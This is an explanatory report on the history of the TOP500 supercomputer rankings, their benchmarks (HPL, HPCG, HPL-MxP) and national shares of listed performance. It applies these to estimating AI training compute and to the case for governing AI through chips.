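# What the history of national supercomputing rankings reveals for AI compute governance

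## The TOP500 and the idea of governing AI through computing power

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest publicly reported supercomputers in the world. A small group of computer scientists has published it every June and November since 1993, which makes it the longest public record of who has large-scale computing power. Its best-known machines do scientific and engineering work, such as simulating the climate, nuclear weapons or oil fields.

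Artificial intelligence now needs computers on the same scale and larger. Training a leading AI model means running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and those chips are expensive and hard to make. Some researchers and governments have therefore proposed to oversee AI by keeping track of the chips. This is usually called compute governance, after the industry's word for computing power. Any version of it needs somebody to know who has the chips. The TOP500's editors have spent more than thirty years collecting very similar information from volunteers, and their experience helps show how far a public record can reveal who holds computing capacity.

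### Operations, speeds and number formats

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. The number of FLOP measures the total work done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and one exaflop is 10^18.

A machine running at one petaflop needs 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, to complete a job of 10^20 operations. LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, ran at 2.198 exaflops in its ranking test, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). At that speed, it would need about 45 seconds for the same job.

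A machine also has more than one speed, because it can store numbers at different lengths. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Small rounding errors can build up over the many steps of a climate simulation, so scientists mostly use 64 bits. AI training tolerates much less precision and mostly uses 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less time to fetch from memory, so the same chip processes many more of them per second.

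The difference can reorder the ranking. HPL, the test that sets the TOP500 order, has a machine solve one very large system of linear equations in 64-bit numbers. A companion test, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do much of the job in shorter numbers and then recover 64-bit accuracy by mathematical means. These are results for three machines on the June 2026 list:

| Machine | TOP500 rank | HPL, 64-bit (exaflops) | HPL-MxP, mixed formats (exaflops) | Ratio |
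|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 1 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan, United States | 2 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank), Japan | 21 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine falls to fourth on the mixed-format test. It has only general-purpose processors, and TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) links its modest gain to that design. CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 AI chips, climbs from 21st to seventh. Experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) thought LineShine's first place might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI, and the mixed-format results are consistent with that view.

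El Capitan's theoretical maximum in 64-bit numbers is 2.82 exaflops, which no real program reaches. On HPCG, a test that depends much more on moving data in and out of memory, it reaches 17.41 petaflops, about 1% of its HPL result. The published test results for this one machine differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, though all are correct, so a figure in exaflops means little without the test and the number format.

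### From the speed of a machine to the size of a training run

People who regulate or study AI models usually care about training compute, the total number of operations that went into training a model. It follows from the hardware by a simple multiplication:

**training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds**

The speed here is the manufacturer's rated maximum for the number format in use. The third factor, utilisation, accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs.

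Epoch AI's *Estimation* estimates the computation used to train ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform a maximum of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1 × 10^21 operations. OpenAI had stated neither the number format nor the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed both. Uncertainty about utilisation alone changes such an estimate by less than a factor of two. An unknown format can matter more. For another model, MedBERT, Epoch AI says that missing details about number format and chip features could change the estimate by a factor of four.

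Analysts can also estimate the total without knowing what hardware was used. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Epoch AI prefers this method when the developer has published enough detail, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. With either method, analysts have to check how operations are counted. Chips often multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some software counts this step as one operation, while chip makers usually count it as two in their specifications.

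Today's machines are far larger than ImageGPT needed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025. The paper defines an AI supercomputer as a system on one continuous site that can support training large models and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. Colossus had 200,000 chips and a combined maximum of 2 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, or about 10^15 per chip. A 100-day run at 40% utilisation would perform roughly 7 × 10^26 operations, about 85,000 times the ImageGPT figure.

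A record of machines can supply only the first two factors, chips and speed. The other two depend on how the owner uses the machine, since the owner may keep it for one enormous run or rent parts of it to hundreds of customers. Hardware therefore sets an upper limit on what somebody could train in a given time, but it isn't evidence that anybody has done so.

Because chips differ so much, analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. The H100 went on sale in late 2022 and was the standard AI chip for the next two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage to estimate the world's cumulative AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The unit is convenient but fairly crude, because two chips with the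 same arithmetic speed can differ widely in memory and in how fast they exchange data. Those differences matter a good deal when a finished model answers users' questions, and Epoch AI (2026) released a separate index for that kind of work in November 2026.

### A list that began as conference statistics

The TOP500 began as a count of supercomputers for a seminar. From 1986, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim in Germany published yearly figures on the number of supercomputers, their makers and their locations. The first count found 187 worldwide, according to Netlib's *Overall Development*, and 63% were made by the American company Cray Research. All were vector machines, which apply the same instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, so simply counting them made sense.

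By the early 1990s, simply counting machines made much less sense, because a count gave large and small machines the same weight. Some makers were selling small vector machines, and others had begun to sell massively parallel ones, which spread a job over many processors. Meuer (2000), in *The TOP500 Project*, named competition from the parallel machines as the major reason for starting again.

Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier spent two years trying other measures. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, recall that they settled on a list of fixed length, ranked by measured speed, which spared them from having to define a supercomputer. They insisted on measured results because makers had been giving "unsubstantiated and often outlandish" estimates for systems that worked unreliably or did not exist. The two men chose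 500 as a practical guess, since they knew of several hundred vector supercomputers and were fairly sure that there were fewer than a thousand.

They presented the first list in Mannheim in June 1993. The top system was a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which had 1,024 processors and a speed of 59.7 gigaflops, or 59.7 billion operations per second, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. LineShine is about 37 million times faster. Strohmaier expected to compile the list only once, but he and Meuer grew curious about how much would change in five months, so they produced a second edition for a conference in Portland, Oregon, that November.

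Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who wrote the original Linpack test, worked on the list from the first edition. Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California later joined as an editor. Meuer died in 2014. The German company Prometeus GmbH operates the project.

Entries come from the sites that run the machines and the companies that build them. TOP500 asks for the maker, model, location, year of installation, type of customer, processors, memory and a test result. The editors compare sources and ask to speak directly to the sites of a random sample of systems. This is a reasonable check on reported machines, but it doesn't cover unreported ones. No law or treaty obliges anyone to take part. Strohmaier told Berkeley Lab in 2012 that in the first years "only those who were sure they would have a good showing" had sent in data. Some owners still don't submit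 data, for commercial or military reasons.

Turnover on the TOP500 has recently fallen sharply. Strohmaier and colleagues reported that until 2012 about 190 of the 500 systems changed from one edition to the next. The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

The list's founders wanted statistics on a market, so none of this makes it a failure by its own standards. They have also complained about how others read it. TOP500's *About* page says politicians tend to treat a machine's rank as valid for every kind of work, when it reflects only the ability to solve a set of linear equations.

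### Why chips look like a good thing to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the general case for compute governance. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, and they did not all agree on which policies would be desirable. They start from the premise that an AI system's capabilities depend heavily on computing power. The compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two years or more, so much of the growth came from developers buying more chips. This concentrates the most powerful systems among organisations that can afford very large clusters.

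They then argue, for four reasons, that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Large clusters are detectable. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon system of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and Pilz and colleagues put a later system, Colossus, at about 300 megawatts. Buildings that use this much power are hard to hide from satellites or the local grid operator. Identifying what is inside them is harder. Sastry and colleagues concede that most large data centers contain ordinary servers rather than AI supercomputers, and that an owner could conceal a site underground or inside another industrial facility at extra cost.

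Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever has them can stop others from using them, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Once an algorithm is published, however, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

The third property is that chips are countable, since they are physical objects with published specifications, whereas nobody has a good way of adding up talent. Sastry and colleagues go further and write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which seems too strong. Someone with access to the building can count chips easily enough, but El Capitan's several speeds show that turning a count into a capacity requires choosing a test and a number format, and those choices can change who comes first.

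The last reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government that can influence these few firms can in principle learn where most new chips go. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this concentration may not last. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now covers six designers, including Huawei and Cambricon in China, though Nvidia remains the largest seller. Chinese engineers also designed LineShine's processors.

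Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing power towards uses they favour, and enforce rules against reckless projects. Visibility comes first because a regulator cannot act on a violation it doesn't know about. Mistaken estimates can also be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when inflated estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for a larger American arsenal.

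Sastry and colleagues raise most of the serious objections to governing AI through computing power. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A small specialised model, in biology for example, might be dangerous without needing much compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount required for a given ability. Close monitoring could expose trade secrets or private data, and it would give a lot of power to whoever does the monitoring. These are stronger objections to using compute as the only basis for regulation than to knowing roughly where the largest concentrations of chips are.

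For that purpose, Sastry and colleagues suggest starting with public information, which they expect to show roughly who has a lot of compute and little more. The TOP500 is an obvious source, and a crude conversion indicates how much of the world's AI compute it covers. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list, achieves 561 petaflops with 14,400 H100s, or about 39 trillion 64-bit operations per second per chip. At that rate, all 500 machines on the June 2026 list, with a combined 18.74 exaflops, would equal about 480,000 H100s. That is about 3% of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents. The share is probably too high, because many of the listed machines speed up less than an H100 does when they switch from 64-bit to shorter numbers.

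Even a complete list would leave some doubt about what it means to "hold" capacity. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so the firm that owns a machine is often not the one training a model on it, and the two may be in different countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. A TOP500 entry names a machine's site and manufacturer but not its customers.

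## How a supercomputer earns its rank

The TOP500 ranks machines by a single number, Rmax, the speed they reached on High Performance Linpack (HPL). The test is older than the list, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the benchmark as "in some sense, an accident". Linpack was a package of programs for solving linear equations, and an appendix to its 1979 users' guide listed how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take.

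The version used for the TOP500 lets each site choose the size of its problem, because 100 equations are too few to test a modern machine. The fastest computer on this test in 1993, a Fujitsu, solved 31,920 equations at once. LineShine, which kept first place in November according to TOP500 (2026), solved more than 37 million.

### Solving and checking the equations

The problem has the form Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers with n rows and n columns, b is a list of n known numbers, and x is the list of n unknowns. The operator picks n and the program fills the table with pseudo-random numbers, so the answer has no practical use.

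The method is the one schools teach for solving two equations. To solve 2p + 3q = 8 and 4p + q = 6, for example, the program picks the equation with the largest multiple of p, which is the second, and subtracts half of it from the first. That removes p and leaves 2.5q = 5, so q is 2 and p is 1. Starting from the largest multiple, called "partial pivoting", stops rounding errors from growing. HPL does this for millions of unknowns and records the multipliers it used, which splits A into two triangular tables (an LU factorisation). Finding x from these tables takes comparatively little work.

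To remove one unknown, the computer updates every number in the remaining part of the table with one multiplication and one subtraction. That part shrinks by a row and a column at every step, so the total is about 2(n−1)² + 2(n−2)² + ... + 2, or roughly (2/3)n³ operations. HPL divides this count by the time taken to get the machine's score.

The program also tests whether the answer is right. It multiplies A by the x it found and measures how far the product is from b:

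**‖Ax − b‖ / (ε × (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n)**

The double bars stand for the size of a table or list, and ε is the rounding error of a 64-bit number, about 10^-16. A correct 64-bit calculation gives a small value, and the program prints "PASSED" if that value is below a threshold, normally 16. SCC23 Benchmarking's *HPL rules and validation*, a guide for a student competition, shows a small cluster's run with a value of 0.002. The cluster solved 102,144 equations in 515 seconds, a speed of 1.38 teraflops (trillion operations per second).

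### LineShine's score, recomputed

LineShine's run had n = 37,647,359 and took 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Anyone can redo the sum:

**(2/3) × 37,647,359³ ÷ 16,181 = 3.557 × 10^22 ÷ 16,181 = 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second**

This is the 2.198 exaflops on the list. At the listed power of 42.2 megawatts, the run would have used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

The odd value of n comes from the size of the machine's memory. A 64-bit number takes eight bytes, so the table filled about 11.3 petabytes. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts the machine's total memory at roughly 13 petabytes. Operators usually fill as much memory as they can (TOP500 suggests about 80%) because a bigger problem gives a better score. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. In LineShine's run, the processors averaged about 25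 million operations for every number in the table, so they could spend most of their time calculating.

The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical maximum, which is calculated from the hardware specifications alone. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores (the calculating units inside its processors). Each runs at 1.55 billion cycles per second and can complete 128 operations per cycle. Multiplying these three numbers gives 2,735.82 petaflops, which matches the TOP500 entry exactly. LineShine reached 80% of its Rpeak on HPL.

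El Capitan reached only 64% of its theoretical maximum speed. That maximum is slightly higher than LineShine's, at 2.82 exaflops against 2.74, as Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* pointed out. LineShine ranks first because it used a larger share of its theoretical speed on this problem.

### What the editors check and what they take on trust

Jack Dongarra collects the Linpack results, and whoever submits an entry agrees that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The editors make random checks with sites, reserve the right to verify any result independently, and can remove an entry without giving a reason. But their published rules don't require an outsider to watch the run.

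Some of the rules concern what counts as a supercomputer. The editors want general-purpose machines that stay in service, and they exclude any system assembled only to get onto the list. They also limit the machines a manufacturer keeps on its own premises to 5% of the total performance it has installed.

Other rules restrict the arithmetic. TOP500 bars Strassen's method, which multiplies large tables of numbers with fewer operations than usual. Since every entrant gets credit for (2/3)n³ operations, a machine using Strassen's method would get credit for operations it had not performed. Entrants also may not solve the problem with numbers shorter than 64 bits and refine the answer afterwards, or use integer arithmetic to imitate 64-bit calculations.

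The ban on emulating 64-bit arithmetic is likely to matter more in future. Some recent AI chips have very little circuitry for 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia now publishes an emulated 64-bit speed for its Rubin chips. A large AI machine built from such chips could do useful 64-bit work by emulation and still get a poor HPL score under the current rules.

The accuracy test cannot enforce these rules by itself. A sample result in SCC25 Benchmarking's *HPL-MXP rules and validation* uses the same threshold of 16 for the mixed-precision test, where shorter numbers are allowed. A small final error is evidence that the machine solved the equations, but it doesn't show which number format the machine used for most of the calculation. The editors could easily spot a gross violation, since no valid score can exceed Rpeak, but a site that used a forbidden shortcut to gain a few percent would be much harder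 to catch.

Some of the published numbers are clearly not measurements. Each entry has a field called Nhalf, meant to be the problem size at which the machine runs at half its best speed. LineShine's Nhalf is 29,880,729, which is exactly the size of its full problem, 37,647,359, divided by the cube root of two. A problem of that size needs half as many operations, so the machine would run at half speed only if it took as long as it did for the full problem. Somebody almost certainly filled in the field with a formula. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it suggests that nobody checks every field closely.

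Ordinary mistakes get through too. Dongarra's report gives LineShine's result on HPCG, another of the tests, as 22.0 petaflops in the text and 21.0 in an appendix. TOP500 warns in its guidance that errors in the Linpack results "are bound to exist". Outsiders can do some checking, at least of the headline score. Dividing LineShine's core count by the 608 cores in each node (a unit of two processors) gives exactly 22,680 nodes, the number in *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about a brain simulation on the machine. The entry is therefore consistent with the paper, although all these figures ultimately come from people who work with LineShine.

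### HPCG and the cost of moving data

HPL suits machines that calculate quickly because it uses each number it fetches from memory many times. Many scientific programs use each number less. An engineer simulating the air around a wing, for example, divides the space into small cells. Each cell directly affects only its neighbours, so the resulting table of equations is almost entirely zeros.

HPCG, short for High Performance Conjugate Gradient, imitates this kind of work. Each row of its table has only about 25 numbers that aren't zero. The program starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly, rereading the table at each step. The processor typically does one multiplication and one addition with each number before it needs the next. The HPCG project requires official runs to last at least half an hour and to use 64-bit numbers throughout. It also forbids compressing the table, which would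 reduce the amount of data to move.

A rough calculation shows why the scores are so low. According to *CerebroSim*, a LineShine node can fetch about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory, or a trillion 64-bit numbers. If the node performed two operations on each number, it would reach 2 teraflops, less than 2% of its theoretical peak of 120.6 teraflops. The whole machine's HPCG result is 0.8% of its Rpeak.

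The June 2026 results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) include these machines:

| Machine | HPL rank | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG rank | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 1 | 2,198 | 1 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, United States | 2 | 1,809 | 2 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier, United States | 3 | 1,353 | 4 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora, United States | 4 | 1,012 | 6 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
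| Fugaku, Japan | 9 | 442 | 3 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 21 | 135 | 8 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

Fugaku is less than half as fast as Aurora on HPL but nearly three times as fast on HPCG, because its processors have fast memory relative to how much arithmetic they can do. The HPCG ranking is less complete than the main list. Germany's JUPITER Booster, fifth on HPL, is missing because its operators have not submitted a result.

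HPCG is a better guide than HPL to the speed of at least one real program on LineShine. The CerebroSim team simulated 86 billion neurons on 18,432 nodes and reached 24.44 petaflops, according to Dongarra. That is about 1% of those nodes' theoretical peak in 64-bit arithmetic.

### HPL-MxP and shorter numbers

Unlike HPL, the mixed-precision test HPL-MxP lets a machine do the compute-intensive LU factorisation in low-precision numbers and then correct the approximate answer (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*).

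To illustrate the correction, suppose a calculator can keep only three digits and has to solve 3x = 1. It gets 0.333. Multiplying this by 3 gives 0.999, which is 0.001 too small. The calculator then solves 3x = 0.001, gets 0.000333 and adds this to the first answer, making 0.333333. One correction has doubled the number of correct digits. HPL-MxP can reuse its factorisation for every correction, so the number of operations per correction grows with n² instead of n³.

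The program calculates the score by dividing the number of operations in an ordinary solution by the shorter time. El Capitan's score of 16.7 exaflops therefore means that it finished as quickly as a machine running at 16.7 exaflops would have using 64-bit numbers throughout.

Aurora came second with 11.6 exaflops and Frontier third with 11.4, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its HPL score, while El Capitan reached 9.2 times its own HPL score.

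LineShine's processors explain most of the difference. Dongarra gives the theoretical speed of a node as 120.6 teraflops with 64-bit numbers, 241.2 with 32-bit and 482.4 with 16-bit. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so 16-bit arithmetic is only four times as fast as 64-bit. AI chips gain far more speed from short numbers because they have extra circuits for multiplying tables of them. LineShine's engineers used most of the speed available to them, reaching 7.92 exaflops, or about 72% of the machine's 16-bit maximum.

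### LineShine in H100s

The world's top-ranked supercomputer has 22,680 nodes, each with a maximum 16-bit speed of 482.4 teraflops, for a total of about 11 exaflops. An Nvidia H100 has a theoretical 16-bit speed of about one petaflop, so by this measure the supercomputer is equivalent to roughly 11,000 H100s.

LineShine is almost four times as fast as Microsoft's Eagle on HPL, but Eagle's 14,400 H100s give it about 30% more 16-bit capacity. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had about 18 times LineShine's 16-bit capacity. A training run that took 100 days on Colossus would take about five years on LineShine if both machines achieved the same share of their theoretical speed.

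The number of H100s that LineShine is equivalent to depends heavily on the test. Each of Eagle's H100s delivered 39 teraflops on HPL. Dividing LineShine's HPL score by that figure gives 56,000 H100s, five times too many for AI training in 16-bit numbers. Comparing 8-bit performance gives about 20,000. But LineShine's 8-bit circuits handle only integers, and developers who train models in 8 bits mostly use floating-point formats, so the 16-bit figure is better for training.

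Even 11,000 may be too high, because it assumes that AI software can use LineShine's processors as effectively as it uses Nvidia's, for which developers have written and tuned programs for many years. Dongarra reports that specially adapted programs can use more than 40% of the capacity of LineShine's matrix circuits, which would be respectable for a training run. He also describes several scientific projects that trained or ran AI models on the machine, but neither these projects nor the 40% figure shows how well it would train a large language model.

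Pilz and colleagues similarly compare Eagle and Fugaku. On HPL, Eagle reaches 561 petaflops and Fugaku 442, so Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast. In 8-bit arithmetic, Eagle has a theoretical maximum of 29 exaflops and Fugaku 4.3, a nearly sevenfold difference. Fugaku has no AI chips, and its general-purpose processors gain about as little speed from shorter numbers as LineShine's do.

### Questions that an HPL rank can answer

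An honestly reported HPL result is good evidence that a working machine of at least a certain size existed on a certain date. Rpeak is weaker evidence, because anyone can calculate it for chips that haven't been installed. To get its HPL score, LineShine had to keep more than 45,000 processors working together on one problem for four and a half hours. Training a large AI model also requires many processors to work together for a long time, so an HPL result is relevant to AI even though the arithmetic is different.

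HPL also works well for comparing machines that use the same chips. El Capitan and HPC7, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, both use AMD's MI300A. El Capitan is 3.2 times as fast as HPC7 on HPL and 2.9 times as fast on HPCG, so the two tests give similar estimates of their relative size. The HPL ratio is a poor guide to AI capacity when machines use different chips, as Eagle and Fugaku do.

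A high rank in 2005 is a better indicator of a machine's all-round computing power than the same rank today. Pilz and colleagues note that a chip's speeds in different number formats used to rise and fall together. This changed when manufacturers added special circuits for short numbers.

For a current machine, the hardware description in a TOP500 entry is more useful for estimating AI capacity than the score. Pilz and colleagues calculated how many AI chips each machine had by dividing the number of accelerator cores in its entry by the number of cores in that type of chip. They tested the method on systems whose chip counts they already knew. Multiplying the chip count by the chip's 16-bit speed gives a reasonable estimate of AI capacity. LineShine has no accelerators to count, so the estimate that its capacity equals that of 11,000 H100s relies on the processor specifications in Dongarra's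 report.

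## How listed computing power has been divided among countries since 1993

The TOP500's editors publish statistics by country with every edition, and journalists and governments often quote them. These statistics include the number of listed machines in each country and each country's share of the combined Rmax of all 500 machines. A machine counts towards the country where it is installed, even if a foreign company built it or foreign customers use it.

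The two measures can differ greatly. In November 2026, for example, China had the world's fastest machine but only 18 of the 500 machines on the list.

### Holders of first place

Only three countries have held first place. American machines led 38 of the 68 editions up to November 2026, Japanese machines 17 and Chinese machines 13.

| Editions | Country | Machines in first place |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | United States | CM-5 |
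| November 1993 | Japan | Numerical Wind Tunnel |
| June 1994 | United States | Intel Paragon XP/S 140 |
| November 1994 to November 1996 | Japan | Numerical Wind Tunnel, SR2201, CP-PACS |
| June 1997 to November 2001 | United States | ASCI Red, ASCI White |
| June 2002 to June 2004 | Japan | Earth Simulator |
| November 2004 to June 2010 | United States | BlueGene/L, Roadrunner, Jaguar |
| November 2010 | China | Tianhe-1A |
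| June and November 2011 | Japan | K computer |
| June and November 2012 | United States | Sequoia, Titan |
| June 2013 to November 2017 | China | Tianhe-2, Sunway TaihuLight |
| June 2018 to November 2019 | United States | Summit |
| June 2020 to November 2021 | Japan | Fugaku |
| June 2022 to November 2025 | United States | Frontier, El Capitan |
| June and November 2026 | China | LineShine |

The top-ranked machine is a poor guide to a country's total capacity. China's Tianhe-2 led the list in November 2013, but Chinese machines together had 19.4% of the listed performance and American machines had 47.3%, according to TOP500 (2014). In the same figures, Switzerland had 963 megaflops (million operations per second) per resident, the United States 371, Japan 177 and China 36.

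A country can also lose the lead quickly. The K computer put Japan back in first place in June 2011 with 8.16 petaflops, according to R&D World, but a year later the American Sequoia reached twice that speed.

### The NEC duties and the Earth Simulator

Japanese competition worried American manufacturers and officials in the 1990s. In 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which is funded largely by the US government, chose supercomputers from the Japanese company NEC for its climate research. Cray Research, which lost the bid, accused NEC of dumping, or selling goods abroad for less than their production cost or their price at home.

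NEC withdrew from the US Commerce Department's investigation, so the department relied on the information it had, including Cray's. In 1997 it set duties of 454% on NEC's vector supercomputers and 173% on Fujitsu's. The duties took effect after the US International Trade Commission found that the imports threatened American industry.

At those rates NEC had little chance of selling a machine in the United States, and the Boulder centre dropped its plan. An NEC computer in Colorado would have counted towards the American total on the TOP500, so the duties protected an American manufacturer without increasing the country's share of the list. The government lifted them in 2001, after Cray agreed to sell NEC's machines in the United States.

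The next year NEC's Earth Simulator, built in Yokohama for climate and earthquake research, reached 35.86 teraflops on Linpack. That was about five times the speed of the previous leader, ASCI White, which was used for nuclear weapons work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Jack Dongarra told the New York Times that the United States had a "Computenik" on its hands, a reference to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. In June 2003 the Earth Simulator was still faster than the next three machines, all American, combined.

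The US government set up a task force on high-end computing in 2003. In 2004 Congress authorised the Department of Energy to build leading machines for civilian research, and the department chose Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee as a main site. Four of Oak Ridge's later computers, Jaguar, Titan, Summit and Frontier, reached first place.

BlueGene/L overtook the Earth Simulator in November 2004, but IBM and Livermore had announced it in 2001, before this alarm. The American reaction probably mattered more for the machines of the following two decades than for regaining the lead.

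### Machines counted and performance added up

On the first list, in June 1993, the United States had 46.4% of the systems and China had none, according to Data Center Knowledge's *America's Supercomputer Might Continues Shrinking*. By November 2006 the United States had 309 of the 500 systems and China had 18. China's number then rose to 228 and has since fallen back to 18.

| List | US systems | US share of performance | Chinese systems | Chinese share of performance |
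|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 264 (52.8%) | 47.3% | 63 (12.6%) | 19.4% |
| November 2017 | 143 (28.6%) | 29.6% | 202 (40.4%) | 35.4% |
| November 2019 | 117 (23.4%) | 37.8% | 228 (45.6%) | 31.9% |
| November 2026 | 163 (32.6%) | 37.8% | 18 (3.6%) | 12.0% |

The 2017 performance shares come from Data Center Dynamics' *China leads supercomputer pack in latest Top500 ranking*. The 2026 shares are calculated from totals reported in ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), which gave 7,400 petaflops for the United States, 2,357 petaflops for China and 19.57 exaflops for the whole list. The system counts are accurate to within about one system. For example, TOP500's announcement of the November 2019 list gave China 227 systems and the United States 118, each differing by one from the count in the table.

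China's number of listed supercomputers rose unevenly. It went from 37 to 109 within a few months in 2015, according to eWeek's *China Makes Its Move in Supercomputers*, and matched the American total of 171 in November 2016. NCSES, a US government statistics agency, noted in *China's Progress in Supercomputers* that most of the Chinese machines were in the bottom half of the list at that point.

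A year later China led in both number of systems and combined speed. The United States had led by 169 systems to 160 six months before, according to Feldman's *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List* (2017). China's machines had a combined speed of 299 petaflops, about 49 more than the American ones, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TOP500 50th List Anniversary*.

In November 2018 the number of American machines on the list fell to 109, its lowest ever, while the American share of total performance rose to 38%, compared with China's 31%, according to CDRinfo. Summit and Sierra, two new machines at Energy Department laboratories, account for much of this divergence. On the November 2019 list, the average American machine ran at 5.3 petaflops and the average Chinese machine at 2.3.

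Counting only systems could therefore exaggerate China's position. The National Science Board's *Trends in High Performance Computing* (2022), an official US report, described China as "dominant in the TOP500 list" because it had 35% of the systems in 2021 and the United States had 30%. China had a smaller share of performance than the United States even in November 2019, when it had almost twice as many systems.

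The number of Chinese systems on the list has fallen in every edition but one since then, mainly because China's computing centres stopped submitting most of their new machines. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that China ranked seventh by number of systems in November 2026. China ranked second by performance in the same edition.

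The United States had 37.8% of listed performance in both November 2019 and November 2026, although the total grew almost twelvefold. Countries other than the United States and China gained most of the share that China lost, rising from about 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2026. Japan had 8.1% in 2026, slightly less than its 9.0% in 2013. Italy had at least 6.6%, most of it from two machines belonging to the energy company Eni.

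### China's share with and without LineShine

China's second place by performance depends entirely on LineShine. Taking the machine out of both the Chinese total and the world total gives a very different share (all figures in petaflops):

**With LineShine: 2,357 ÷ 19,570 = 12.0%**

**Without LineShine: (2,357 − 2,198) ÷ (19,570 − 2,198) = 159 ÷ 17,372 = 0.9%**

Without LineShine, China's listed total would be 159 petaflops, 93 of them from Sunway TaihuLight, which first appeared in 2016. The other 16 Chinese machines average about four petaflops each. Ten other countries, including Finland, Spain and South Korea, each have a single listed machine faster than all 17 combined, so China would rank eleventh at best.

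China's listed capacity multiplied between the November 2025 and June 2026 lists, when LineShine, which TOP500 called "a previously unlisted system", first appeared. Its actual capacity may have grown earlier, since LineShine's operators could have had the hardware well before they submitted a result. In mid-2025, China's share of the list was only about 2%, while Pilz and colleagues put its share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at around 15%.

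The table below repeats this calculation for other dates and for the United States. The last column excludes the machines named in each row from both the national and the world total.

| List | Country | Machines removed | Share with them | Share without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | China | Tianhe-2 | 19.4% | 6.8% |
| June 2019 | United States | Summit, Sierra | 38.4% | 27.0% |
| November 2019 | China | TaihuLight, Tianhe-2A | 31.9% | 25% |
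| November 2026 | United States | El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora | 37.8% | 21% |
| November 2026 | China | LineShine | 12.0% | 0.9% |

National shares have always depended to some extent on a few large machines. CDRinfo reported that Summit and Sierra alone had 15.6% of the June 2019 list's total performance. But the United States would still lead every other country in 2026 without its three fastest machines, and China would have kept a quarter of the list's performance in 2019 without its two fastest. China's 2019 share depended on more than 200 medium-sized systems, though many were ordinary commercial machines that may have had little relevance to science or AI.

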